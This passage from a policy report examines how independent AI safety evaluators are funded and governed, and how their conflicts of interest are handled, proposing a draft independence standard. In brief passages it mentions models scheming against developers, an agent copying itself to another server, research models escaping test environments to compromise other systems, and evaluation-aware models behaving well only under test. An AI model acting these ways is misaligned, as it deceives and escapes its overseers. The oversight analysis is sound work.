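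METR refuses payment from AI companies and donations from their employees, although it accepts free tokens. It receives other donations and a small income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks.

Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. It prefers to charge clients, and generally asks for fair market value until the field develops a better mechanism. It refuses work if payment depends on the outcome. It also refuses other grants or investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

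It makes sense for Apollo to charge fees but ban other money. A company could reward a mild report with a generous grant the following year, and nobody could prove a connection. A fee for a defined piece of work leaves less room for such a reward. But "fair market value" is hard to check when only a handful of companies buy this kind of evaluation, and even a fairly priced contract gives the evaluator a reason to want the next one.

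Transluce's rules allow it to take both fees and donations. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, permits money from AI developers and their employees but rules out funding that would give the funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from these sources. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and none came directly from the companies.

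More than a third of Transluce's revenue therefore came from people employed by two companies whose models it might evaluate. METR would have had to refuse all of it. Because the donations come from individuals, no executive can cut them off with a single decision. But the donors share employers and many probably own stock in them, so a harsh report could displease many donors at once. The policy doesn't limit how much of Transluce's revenue can come from such donors, so it would allow 60% as long as Transluce published the figure.

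However, nobody outside Transluce could make this criticism without those figures, which show how large the possible source of influence is. Readers cannot see this for most evaluators.

Under its policy, Transluce treats an affiliated body such as the OpenAI Foundation as an AI developer if substantially the same people govern it, so OpenAI's money would still count as developer money if it came through the foundation. If a developer pays for an evaluation, Transluce will disclose the payment and require the developer to disclose it too, including when the developer uses the evaluation to satisfy a regulator. A legislator who reads only the developer's account should therefore still learn who paid. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, about two weeks before OpenAI announced their agreement.

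Transluce's definition of a "developer employee" leaves a gap because it covers only donors who worked for the developer when they gave the money. Someone who left Anthropic in June with $50 million of shares and donated in July would not count toward the 32%, and neither would an investor who had never worked there.

### Evaluators' own policies on people

All three organisations also have rules for staff who have a personal stake in the company under evaluation. Apollo keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off evaluations of it. Transluce does the same for anyone who works for the developer or has a "significant financial interest" in it, including through a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Its policy sets no threshold for "significant". It defines "direct equity" but never uses the term in its rules, so readers cannot tell whether $10,000 of shares would keep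 someone off a project.

Transluce's employees, board members and contractors who carry out or oversee an evaluation must report other potential conflicts. Transluce may respond by taking the person off the evaluation or having others check their work more closely. Covering board members matters because one who owns shares in Anthropic could discourage a critical report without helping to write it.

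METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where possible and discloses any that remain. The test in its policy is whether a tie would make a reasonable outsider trust the assessment less, so it can also cover ties that nobody thought to list.

Suppose a researcher who left OpenAI four months ago joins an evaluation of its latest model. The researcher has sold every share but still has dinner with the old team each week. The answer to AEF-1's question about current employment is "no". Apollo's rule does not apply because the researcher has no financial interest. Transluce's minimum rule would not keep the researcher off the project, although the friendships might count as a potential conflict to report. METR's question would probably cover this case, since many readers would trust the report less if they knew about the dinners.

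The drawback is that METR has to answer on the reader's behalf. Its staff know their colleagues and may be confident that a friendship makes no difference, but a stranger might reasonably disagree. A numerical rule, such as a ban on anyone who has worked for the company in the past two years, would be cruder but easier for an outsider to check.

None of these policies gives readers anyone to appeal to. If Transluce left a large donor out of its figures, or METR overlooked a conflict of interest created by a marriage, the public would most likely find out from a journalist or a rival.

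### The Forum's terms for embedded evaluators

When companies promised to let evaluators work inside them, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for stricter terms. Its open letter to frontier AI companies, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, appeared on 18 September 2026 with more than a hundred signatories. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio, three organisations that stand to gain work if companies agree.

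Under the letter's terms, frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators. Evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies, accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings, and keep full editorial control.

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on the same day. Their joint business group looks like the kind of "other significant commercial business" that the Forum wanted to exclude. So Anthropic's first agreement with an embedded evaluator appears to fail the Forum's minimum conditions, though Accenture might meet AEF-1's rule on control.

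The Forum lets companies pay evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the findings. A company can easily meet this rule by paying a fixed fee for every report, and still decline to renew the contract after a bad one. To deal with this, the Forum wants companies to protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and wants funding arrangements that leave evaluators confident they will keep their income after an unflattering report. It does not describe such an arrangement. A pooled fund might provide one, but an ordinary contract between a company and its evaluator would not.

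The terms on publication are more specific. A company could redact a report only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, personal privacy, security or public safety, so it could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. However, Anthropic could probably have defended many of its redactions to METR's November study as protecting intellectual property, because it said it was removing information that could help other developers. Companies would also have to finish redacting within a time limit, which would stop them from delaying a report indefinitely but would not restore the evidence they removed.

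The Forum also wants evaluators to be able to speak directly to a company's board. If managers redacted a worrying result so that the public couldn't see it, the directors could still hear about it from the evaluator and ask questions. The Forum's general benchmark for evaluators' access is the access given to the company's own highly privileged employees, and it includes private conversations with relevant staff. It allows exceptions to protect customers' data and other third parties.

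Another condition is that companies bring in several evaluators with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them explain their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. This would help even if no evaluator were fully independent, because a company would find it harder to satisfy them all. Readers would also learn where the evidence supports more than one interpretation.

Everyone signed in a personal capacity, so the letter does not bind even the organisations where they work. The Forum wants others to codify and enforce such conditions, and describes embedded evaluation as a complement to broader outside oversight.

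Twelve days later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) added that an evaluator with good access might still achieve little if the company gave it too few resources or ignored its findings when making decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators work from a developer's specific safety claims and publicly report whether they could verify or falsify those claims. Apollo wrote the proposal to address the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer.

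Apollo's design might also help evaluators stay independent. If a company commits to a claim such as "our monitoring would catch an agent copying itself to another server", the evaluator has less freedom to switch to an easier question halfway through, and readers can see whether it answered the original one. But a company that writes its own claims can make them modest. Unless the evaluator can add claims of its own, it could honestly verify every claim and never examine the risk that most worried its staff.

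### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum's members for their ties to the AI industry, some people involved in the project pointed to AEF-1 in response. Bak-Coleman then published a second critique on 3 December 2026, arguing that AEF-1 falls well below normal practice in other fields.

Some of this is about style. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one. By Bak-Coleman's count, nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, and around a third are to its authors' own work. A long standard can still be good, but medical journals have dealt with industry influence for decades, and it is odd for a standard on the subject not to draw on what they learned.

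Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented story about the rag dolls Raggedy Ann and Andy. They start an AI company, and their father invests in it. Andy gives his shares to Ann, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While Andy is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity to replace what he gave away. Andy also worries that a critical report would end his invitations. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

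Section 2.4 has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, and a pending job offer from the company under evaluation is obviously one, so Andy would break the standard if he kept quiet. But he could truthfully answer every specific question without revealing the offer, and an outsider who saw a clean checklist would have little reason to look further.

#### Recent and future jobs

The most convincing objection is that AEF-1's employment question covers only current jobs. The question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the company or a direct competitor, so it misses someone who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

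Bak-Coleman found three examples:

- One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the November assessment of Anthropic's research. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and contributed to the system card for its model GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model.
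- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not show Cunningham's recent job.

The METR example is less damaging than it first appears, because Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's own assessment. METR volunteered this information, which the checklist had not asked for. But a less careful evaluator could have given the same "No" and said nothing else.

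The Forum could fix this by asking about the past four years and any current job talks. The usual defence of evaluators' ties, that there are too few experts, would not be a good reason to refuse, because former employees could keep working on evaluations and readers would only be told about their past jobs. Barring people from an evaluation while they negotiate a job with the company is stricter, but it would affect few people at any one time.

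#### Control by a rival

Section 2.2 bars control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors, so OpenAI could in theory control an evaluator that judged Anthropic. The evaluator might then be too harsh instead of too lenient, which would mislead the public just as much.

When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, they treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with a product in the guideline. The member may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

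Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which assesses OpenAI and has received investment from Anthropic. If Anthropic still owns its stake, another item in section 2.4 of AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would therefore reveal this tie but not forbid it, which may be the right result for a small shareholding.

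The Forum could bar control by an AI company's competitors by adding "or its direct competitors" to section 2.2. The employment question already mentions competitors, so their omission from section 2.2 may be an oversight. The open letter goes further than AEF-1 because it opposes letting any frontier AI company own or govern embedded evaluators.

#### Family and friends

AEF-1's family rules focus on direct equity held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. They don't cover a sister with a fortune in shares, so the checklist misses Andy's gift to Ann. Transluce's recusal rule names the same relatives. But Brookings requires approval even when a close relative only works for an organisation that funds the scholar's research.

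A standard can't sensibly require people to list all their friends. But it could require evaluators to say whether anyone on the evaluation has a close relative, partner or housemate at the company, and leave other friendships to a general question like METR's. Many evaluators would have to answer "yes" because the field is so small. That might embarrass them at first, but readers could tell whether a report was written by five people with close ties or only one.

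#### Access and donors' stakes

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot address how the hope of future access influences current evaluations. Any standard that evaluators write for themselves has this limit. The Forum can tell its members what to disclose, but it cannot make OpenAI invite a critic back. It could, however, ask evaluators whether they were negotiating further access while writing a report, and whether this affected the text. METR volunteered this kind of information after its investigation at OpenAI.

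Finally, Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could disclose all its staff's shares while a donor who paid half their salaries owned a hundred times as much. An evaluator can't be expected to know what every donor owns, but it could ask anyone who provides more than, say, 5% of its budget to declare large holdings in AI companies, and publish the answers. Some donors might refuse and give their money elsewhere, so an evaluator might want the whole field to adopt the rule at once.

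### Rules from public bodies

Governments could enforce independence rules from outside, which evaluators' own policies don't provide for. The European Union has gone furthest, with a code of practice for general-purpose AI published in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces for such models.

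Under the code, a company can go without an external evaluator if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early enough and found nobody suitable. The company also appoints the evaluator, the same power that caused trouble in Gujarat. Much therefore depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets "qualified" and "independent". It held a workshop on both terms and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. If the standard of independence is very strict, few evaluators will meet it, and more companies may be able to say that they found none.

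In the United States, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys a growing number of plans from Congress, the states, the executive branch and industry. Among the federal plans, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act provides for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies outside the AI companies, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Neither was law as of 4 December 2026, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

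The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a private verifier would have more room to decide what counts as safe. This makes the verifier's independence more important. If companies could choose and pay their verifiers, the Institute for Law & AI's objection to that arrangement would also apply.

Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would not need a company's fee or invitation. Developers would also be liable for certain harms their models cause others, so a company would still have to consider those harms after a favourable evaluation. But the evaluators would answer to an administration, which could withhold results for political reasons, as CAISI's experience suggests. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start even if Congress passed them, so private evaluators' own rules will matter for some time.

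A legal requirement can also make things worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, leave out the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. For instance, a company that had bought an easy assessment could point to it after an accident as proof that it had been careful.

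### Gaps in the rules

The table pairs each of the eight channels of influence with the strongest relevant rule from AEF-1, the Forum's letter or the three evaluators' policies. Evaluators have the most control over money and equity, because they can refuse or disclose them. Nothing in these texts prevents a company from not inviting an evaluator back. An evaluator can also comply with all of them while its main donor is a large shareholder in the company it evaluates.

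| Channel | Strongest rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fees and other business | METR takes no money from AI companies; the Forum's letter opposes other significant business | The letter, Apollo and Transluce all allow ordinary fees |
| Free model use | Transluce discloses credits in the research that uses them | An evaluator may still come to depend on them |
| Renewal of access | The Forum asks companies not to retaliate | A company can decline to renew and give another reason |
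| Control over publication | The Forum wants full editorial control and limited grounds for redaction | Companies can interpret "intellectual property" broadly |
| Equity | Transluce owns no equity in AI developers and recuses staff with significant interests | Small holdings, and shares owned by siblings or friends |
| Hiring | METR's reasonable-person question can cover past jobs and job talks | AEF-1 asks only about current jobs |
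| Donors with stakes in AI | METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies | Investors and former employees can still give |
| Friendship and marriage | METR's reasonable-person question can cover any close tie | METR decides what a reasonable person would think |

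## Applying the charity and think-tank rules to lab-funded evaluators

Evaluators' own rules do not stop an AI company from dropping an evaluator that criticizes it, or give readers anyone to complain to. Charity law has an outside enforcer, the IRS, and a think tank with mixed leadership has insiders with a reason to object to bias. Combining the two might fill these gaps. One way to test this is to write down the combined rules and apply them to real evaluators.

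### A draft standard

The draft below was written for this report to test the analogy, and no government, evaluator or AI company has adopted it. It combines the most useful parts of both models and fixes the faults that are easy to fix, so that the proposal has the best chance of working.

1. Speech: an evaluator may not promote or disparage any AI company beyond what its evidence supports.
2. Method: its reports must back their conclusions with facts, present those facts without distortion, avoid inflammatory language and explain the reasoning to their readers.
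3. Money: at least a third of its support over five years must come from a broad range of sources. One AI company's money counts towards that third only up to 2% of total support. Fees, free model use, and gifts from the company's employees and large shareholders all count as the company's money.
4. Leadership: people with ties to AI companies may not form a majority of its board, and neither may people who share one view of how dangerous AI is.
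5. Conflicts: it must publish its conflict rules, its sources of income and the terms of its access. It may do no other significant business with a company it evaluates. Nobody may evaluate their own work, or a company with which they are discussing a job.
6. Sanction: an outside body hears complaints, publishes its decisions and can withdraw the evaluator's accreditation. AI companies that have promised to use independent evaluators may not count reports from one that has lost it.

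The rules on speech, method and money come from charity law, and the sanction is adapted from the IRS's power to revoke a tax exemption. The other two rules follow think-tank practice, with additions from financial auditing and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

### What an evaluator may say about a company

A charity can obey the campaign ban by keeping quiet about candidates. But an evaluator has to judge named companies, so an exact copy of the ban would forbid its work. METR would have broken such a ban in May, when it wrote that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

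The draft avoids this by forbidding only praise or criticism that goes beyond the evidence. METR's review would pass because METR gave its reasons. For example, it pointed to problems with the survey and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR would have broken the rule if it had also advised readers to switch to OpenAI's models, which the review did not compare with Anthropic's.

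But this makes the rule much harder to enforce. Anyone can recognise an endorsement of a candidate, but only an expert can tell whether "very low risk" goes beyond the evidence, and experts may disagree. The enforcer could probably act only in obvious cases, such as an evaluator that called a model "safe" after testing only whether it would help with cyberattacks.

The IRS rule that charities doing business with political candidates must treat them all equally carries over better, because an evaluator could offer every AI company the same tests at the same price. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* came fairly close to this. METR wrote a private report for each participating company, then a public one covering them all. But the companies still approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so equal treatment did not remove their control over what it could publish.

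A bigger problem is that the campaign ban limits what a charity can say but doesn't address dependence on a client. An evaluator afraid of losing a client is more likely to say too little than too much. It could leave a worrying result out of its summary without breaking the rule, because it would not have promoted anyone. It could even cite the rule as a reason for dropping a criticism it could have defended.

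The best reply is to add a duty to report. Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI shows how this could work. Apollo is to examine four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developer's control and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such subversion. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo's two public reports will include the questions it could not assess. If every evaluator listed its questions in advance and accounted for each one at the end, readers would notice a missing answer.

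Companies have a good deal of influence over the questions evaluators ask, and a missing question could go unnoticed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles to guide outside assessors. One principle is that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before publication. That is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it also lets a company announce the fault and the repair together. Evaluators would need the right to add their own questions.

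### Judging methods when the evidence is secret

The IRS's methodology test suits evaluators because two evaluators can reach opposite conclusions and both pass. It also resembles advice from Canada's federal industry department, ISED, whose post *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators report enough for readers to understand their results, trust them and use them responsibly.

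However, the test is much weaker if readers cannot see the facts. When a think tank publishes a study of the minimum wage, an opponent can usually find the same employment figures and look for mistakes. Holz argues in *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026) that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently disclosed that research models had gone beyond their intended test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for disclosing this, but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered or reproduced what happened.

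Evaluators could answer this objection by publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to someone who must keep it confidential but can check that the public version is fair. Transluce has agreed to something similar for a six-week pilot at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use. But the complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

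A worrying result about an unreleased model would therefore reach people with some power to act on it. The committee is meant to be independent of OpenAI's management, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance, so its approval may not reassure sceptical outsiders much. A regulator would be a better recipient. It could compare the two versions and announce whether the redactions had changed the overall message, without revealing any secrets.

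Sealed evidence protects readers from misleading redactions, but not from gaps in what the company handed over. The investigators of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident complained that OpenAI's data were incomplete, and a file sealed at that point would have had the same gaps. The regulator would therefore also need the power to demand records directly from the company.

### How much of the money can come from one company

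The draft's money rule closes several loopholes in the public support test by counting fees, free tokens and employees' gifts as the company's money, but it still allows more dependence than it appears to. Suppose an evaluator receives $20 million over five years, $13 million from one AI company and $7 million from many small donors. The company's money counts as broad support only up to 2% of the total, or $0.4 million. Broad support is then $7.4 million, or 37%, so the evaluator passes even though one company provides 65% of its income.

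This happens because the tax test measures whether a charity has enough public support, not whether it could survive losing its largest donor. A direct ceiling on the share of an evaluator's budget that any one AI company can provide would work better. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes nonprofit auditors funded by companies, governments and outside donors, with no single funder essential to any auditor. Under a 20% ceiling, an evaluator with a $4 million annual budget could take at most $800,000 from any one AI company. Losing that money would hurt, but the evaluator could probably keep operating.

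Under a 20% ceiling, an evaluator paid only by AI companies would also need at least five of them as clients. There are few frontier developers, so most evaluators would need some money from governments or philanthropists.

The ceiling would not limit dependence on access, because access has no obvious price. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and says these companies have provided both access and tokens. An accountant can value tokens at the price other customers pay, but a desk inside Anthropic with permission to read its internal documents has no market price. METR could stay far below any ceiling on money and still have to abandon much of its research if companies stopped giving it access.

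### Who would notice a breach

Rival political parties help enforce the campaign ban. If a charity endorses a Democrat, Republicans will probably hear about it and have a reason to complain to the IRS. OpenAI would similarly like to know if an evaluator had gone easy on Anthropic, but it cannot see what the evaluator saw. Anthropic can see it, but it benefits from the leniency and controls the evaluator's access.

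OpenAI's new programme shows how much that control can cover. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow access. Only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

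One reply is to have several evaluators answer the same question. Each would then have a professional reason to avoid missing a problem that another might find, even if the client would prefer that they all miss it. OpenAI's four assessors are mostly answering different questions. Transluce, for instance, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, so it might not find out if METR softened its findings about the large training run.

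Adding evaluators also helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard statistical formula to show this for AI systems that audit other AI systems. If there are *n* auditors, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0 they miss faults independently of one another, and at ρ = 1 they always miss the same ones. At ρ = 0.5, four auditors are worth 4 / 2.5, or 1.6 independent auditors, and no number of them is worth more than two.

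Nobody has measured ρ for human evaluators, and it could be low. But several evaluators share funders, methods and past colleagues. They also use AI agents to read transcripts, as METR's and Redwood's investigators did at OpenAI. If those agents run on the same family of models as the system under evaluation, they may have the same blind spots. A company with three evaluators from the AI safety community would probably learn more by adding a security firm than a fourth evaluator from that community.

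Evaluators can also publicise how companies treat them. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right, which Apollo considers essential, to explain the conditions and limitations of its work. If all evaluators published this information, outsiders could see when a company had cut access after a critical report. The embarrassment might deter some companies, but restoring the access would require a law or an enforceable contract.

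### A board without two parties

People's views on AI don't divide into two camps as stable as the Democrats and Republicans. The same person may oppose regulation, own shares in Anthropic and think AI could cause human extinction.

People's ties also change quickly. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment. A board member in that position could count as an outsider in September and an insider by December. Views about risk should sometimes change too. A board member who becomes more worried after reading the evidence may be doing the job properly, but the board is then no longer balanced.

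The draft deals with part of this by treating members' ties to AI companies separately from their views on AI risk. On a board of six, for instance, three members could have worked for AI companies and three could have not. Each group could include one person who thinks the danger is grave, one who thinks it is exaggerated and one who is unsure. Former employees would then disagree among themselves about risk, so the board would be less likely to split into an industry side and a safety side.

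Someone still has to classify each member's views, and a founder could pick a "sceptic" who has only mild doubts. Labels would matter less if each member wrote down, before an evaluation began, what they expected it to find and what would change their mind. The evaluator could publish these notes with the report. If a member who had expected serious problems signed a reassuring report, their signature would be better evidence than one from a member who had expected good news.

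But board members can only vouch for evidence they have seen. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work on site, and it can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. A company could use similar screening to keep a hostile board member from seeing the evidence. A regulator could vet board members instead, as governments do when they clear people to see classified documents.

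### Conflict rules and someone to enforce them

The think tanks' conflict rules need little adjustment, because job offers and shares can tempt an AI evaluator just as they can tempt an economist at Brookings. Evaluators can disclose either without revealing a company's secrets. AI companies have begun to accept such rules. For example, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has sections on conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and dispute resolution.

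No agency yet enforces rules for evaluators the way the IRS does for charities. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but that lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do. Desai suggests accreditation and independent reviews of assessors' work as ways to verify that assessors are competent and impartial.

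Accreditation could start before any government acts. The signatories of the White House accord could agree to count only assessments by accredited evaluators. Without such an agreement, losing accreditation would do an evaluator little harm. Charities fear the IRS because it can revoke a valuable tax exemption, but AI companies can now hire evaluators that no one has accredited.

The accreditor would also need money. If evaluators paid for accreditation and could choose among several accreditors, they might shop for a lenient one, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. A single accreditor with compulsory fees would avoid this. A government agency would too, but it might come under political pressure, as CAISI's experience suggests.

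Even a well-funded accreditor might hesitate to use its main sanction, withdrawing accreditation, because there are so few experienced evaluators. Expelling METR, for example, could leave the public with worse information for a year or two. The IRS usually issues a warning instead of revoking a tax exemption, and an accreditor could likewise begin by publishing the breach and requiring a correction. It could then suspend the evaluator from one type of work before withdrawing accreditation.

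Making accredited evaluations compulsory would give the sanction more force, but the law's scope would then matter. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology, its scope appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour. If a law on frontier AI covered only tests before release, a company could comply by obtaining a short, favourable evaluation while running a more capable model internally with no outside scrutiny.

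### Three arrangements under the draft

The table applies the draft to Accenture and METR at Anthropic, and to Goodfire at OpenAI. A pass "in fact" means the evaluator meets the rule. It doesn't prove that the evaluator's judgement is unaffected, which nobody can observe directly. A pass "in appearance" means a reasonable, informed outsider would believe the evaluator's judgement is safe from the kind of influence the rule addresses. "Undecided" means public information supports either answer.

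| Rule | Accenture, in fact | Accenture, in appearance | METR, in fact | METR, in appearance | Goodfire, in fact | Goodfire, in appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Undecided | Fail | Pass | Pass | Undecided | Undecided |
| Method | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Pass | Undecided | Undecided |
| Money | Undecided | Fail | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Fail |
| Leadership | Fail | Fail | Undecided | Fail | Undecided | Undecided |
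| Conflicts | Fail | Fail | Fail | Undecided | Undecided | Fail |
| Sanction | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

All three evaluators fail the last rule because no accreditor exists. That is not their fault, and they could pass if someone set one up.

#### Accenture at Anthropic

Accenture's main problem is the ban on other significant business, which it fails because its business with Anthropic gives it a reason to want good news about Claude. Besides their joint business group, the two companies planned to invest together in a "Claude Center of Excellence" inside Accenture. Both have announced these arrangements, so Accenture would satisfy a rule that required only disclosure.

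The same business weakens the case that Accenture's leadership is independent, because they answer to shareholders who profit when the firm sells services built on Claude. It also makes outsiders less likely to trust what Accenture says about Claude, however careful its Faculty team is.

Whether Accenture would pass the funding rule depends on whether the rule is applied to the whole firm or to the team doing the evaluations. The firm would probably pass because it has many other clients. But a team that mainly evaluates Anthropic's models would depend heavily on Anthropic, and its managers would know that. Charity law looks at the whole organisation, which suits a small nonprofit better than a large consulting firm. For a firm like Accenture, the rule should apply to the evaluation team.

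Sending Faculty to evaluate another developer might not solve the problem. Anthropic's announcement mentions Accenture's "deep partnerships with leading cloud providers", and some of the largest cloud providers also develop AI models. A consulting firm that helps its clients adopt AI probably does some business with almost every developer it could evaluate.

#### METR at Anthropic

METR does best on speech, because it has criticised Anthropic's evidence, accepted some of Anthropic's conclusions and given reasons for both. An informed outsider could reasonably take this as a sign of a sound method, but can't check the reasoning in the November study because of its redactions.

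Anthropic's newer terms may help. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the October agreement, quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto METR's publications. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But for the study published three weeks later, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. If the narrower terms apply to future reports, METR might pass the rule on method in fact as well.

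METR fails the rule on conflicts because an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic stayed on the assessment. METR disclosed this, so an outsider might decide that one person in a larger team did not matter much. Readers would not have to make that judgment if a firm rule had kept the evaluator off the assessment.

Whether METR meets the funding rules depends on how much its free tokens are worth across all its work, and on whether the RAND money that Gyges traced to Coefficient Giving should count as money from Anthropic's shareholders. Its leadership problem is mostly one of appearance, because some critics object to its closeness to the companies and others to its links to effective altruism. METR could answer both groups by appointing board members they trust, which would be much easier than replacing its donors.

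#### Goodfire at OpenAI

Goodfire is hard to assess because its work at OpenAI is not mainly for the public. It will publish what it learns as the work progresses, according to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, but readers may see too little to judge Goodfire's conclusions or how it reached them.

Goodfire would also be partly evaluating its own work if it helped fix a training run and then reported that the run was going well. It could avoid this by giving the two jobs to different people, so it may still satisfy the rule in fact. For now, an outsider would have reason to doubt the arrangement.

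Goodfire might comply with the funding rule and still look compromised. How much Anthropic's investment in the company counted would depend on its size. OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire would not count, because no money changed hands, but an outsider might still worry about a future offer.

OpenAI may still have been right to hire Goodfire despite these results, since Goodfire's researchers could do more for the safety of OpenAI's models than a stricter evaluator would. The simplest remedy would be to call the work safety engineering and not count it towards OpenAI's promise of outside evaluation.

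### Independence and the quality of evidence

An evaluator could satisfy all six rules and still produce a useless report. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published in the month that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators access, discusses how to make the results useful once companies have done so. An independent evaluator working inside an AI company still has to choose the right tests, run them properly and get reliable data.

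Ghanem and Al-Bander write that a high grade for independence on a badly designed audit "buys only well-attested irrelevance". They score each audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, on how many technical components the auditor shares with the system, and on whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, so independence from the client may not be what limits an audit.

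On the control scale, a separate organisation that the company pays scores 2, and one that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, scores 3. On the evidence scale, records that the AI company controls score only 1, because the company could change them without anyone noticing. The transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation came from OpenAI, so an audit based on them would probably get an overall grade of 1 at most. Moving the evaluator to a common fund could raise its control score from 2 to 3 without changing the overall grade.

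A company could raise the evidence score by taking a digital fingerprint of its logs as it makes them and giving the fingerprint to an outside witness. If anyone later altered the logs, they would no longer match the fingerprint. A match would not show that the logs were complete, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to state what each important record covers and what it leaves out.

METR's May review shows the difference between independence and evidence. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because there had been no public reports of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any key field. Independence made it easier for METR to call Anthropic's argument weak, but METR needed other evidence to judge that the conclusion was probably right.

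Some problems would remain even if an evaluator had no ties to anyone. Apollo Research (2026) describes "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. A deceptive model with this ability could behave well throughout a test and differently afterwards, so an honest report of the results would mislead the public.

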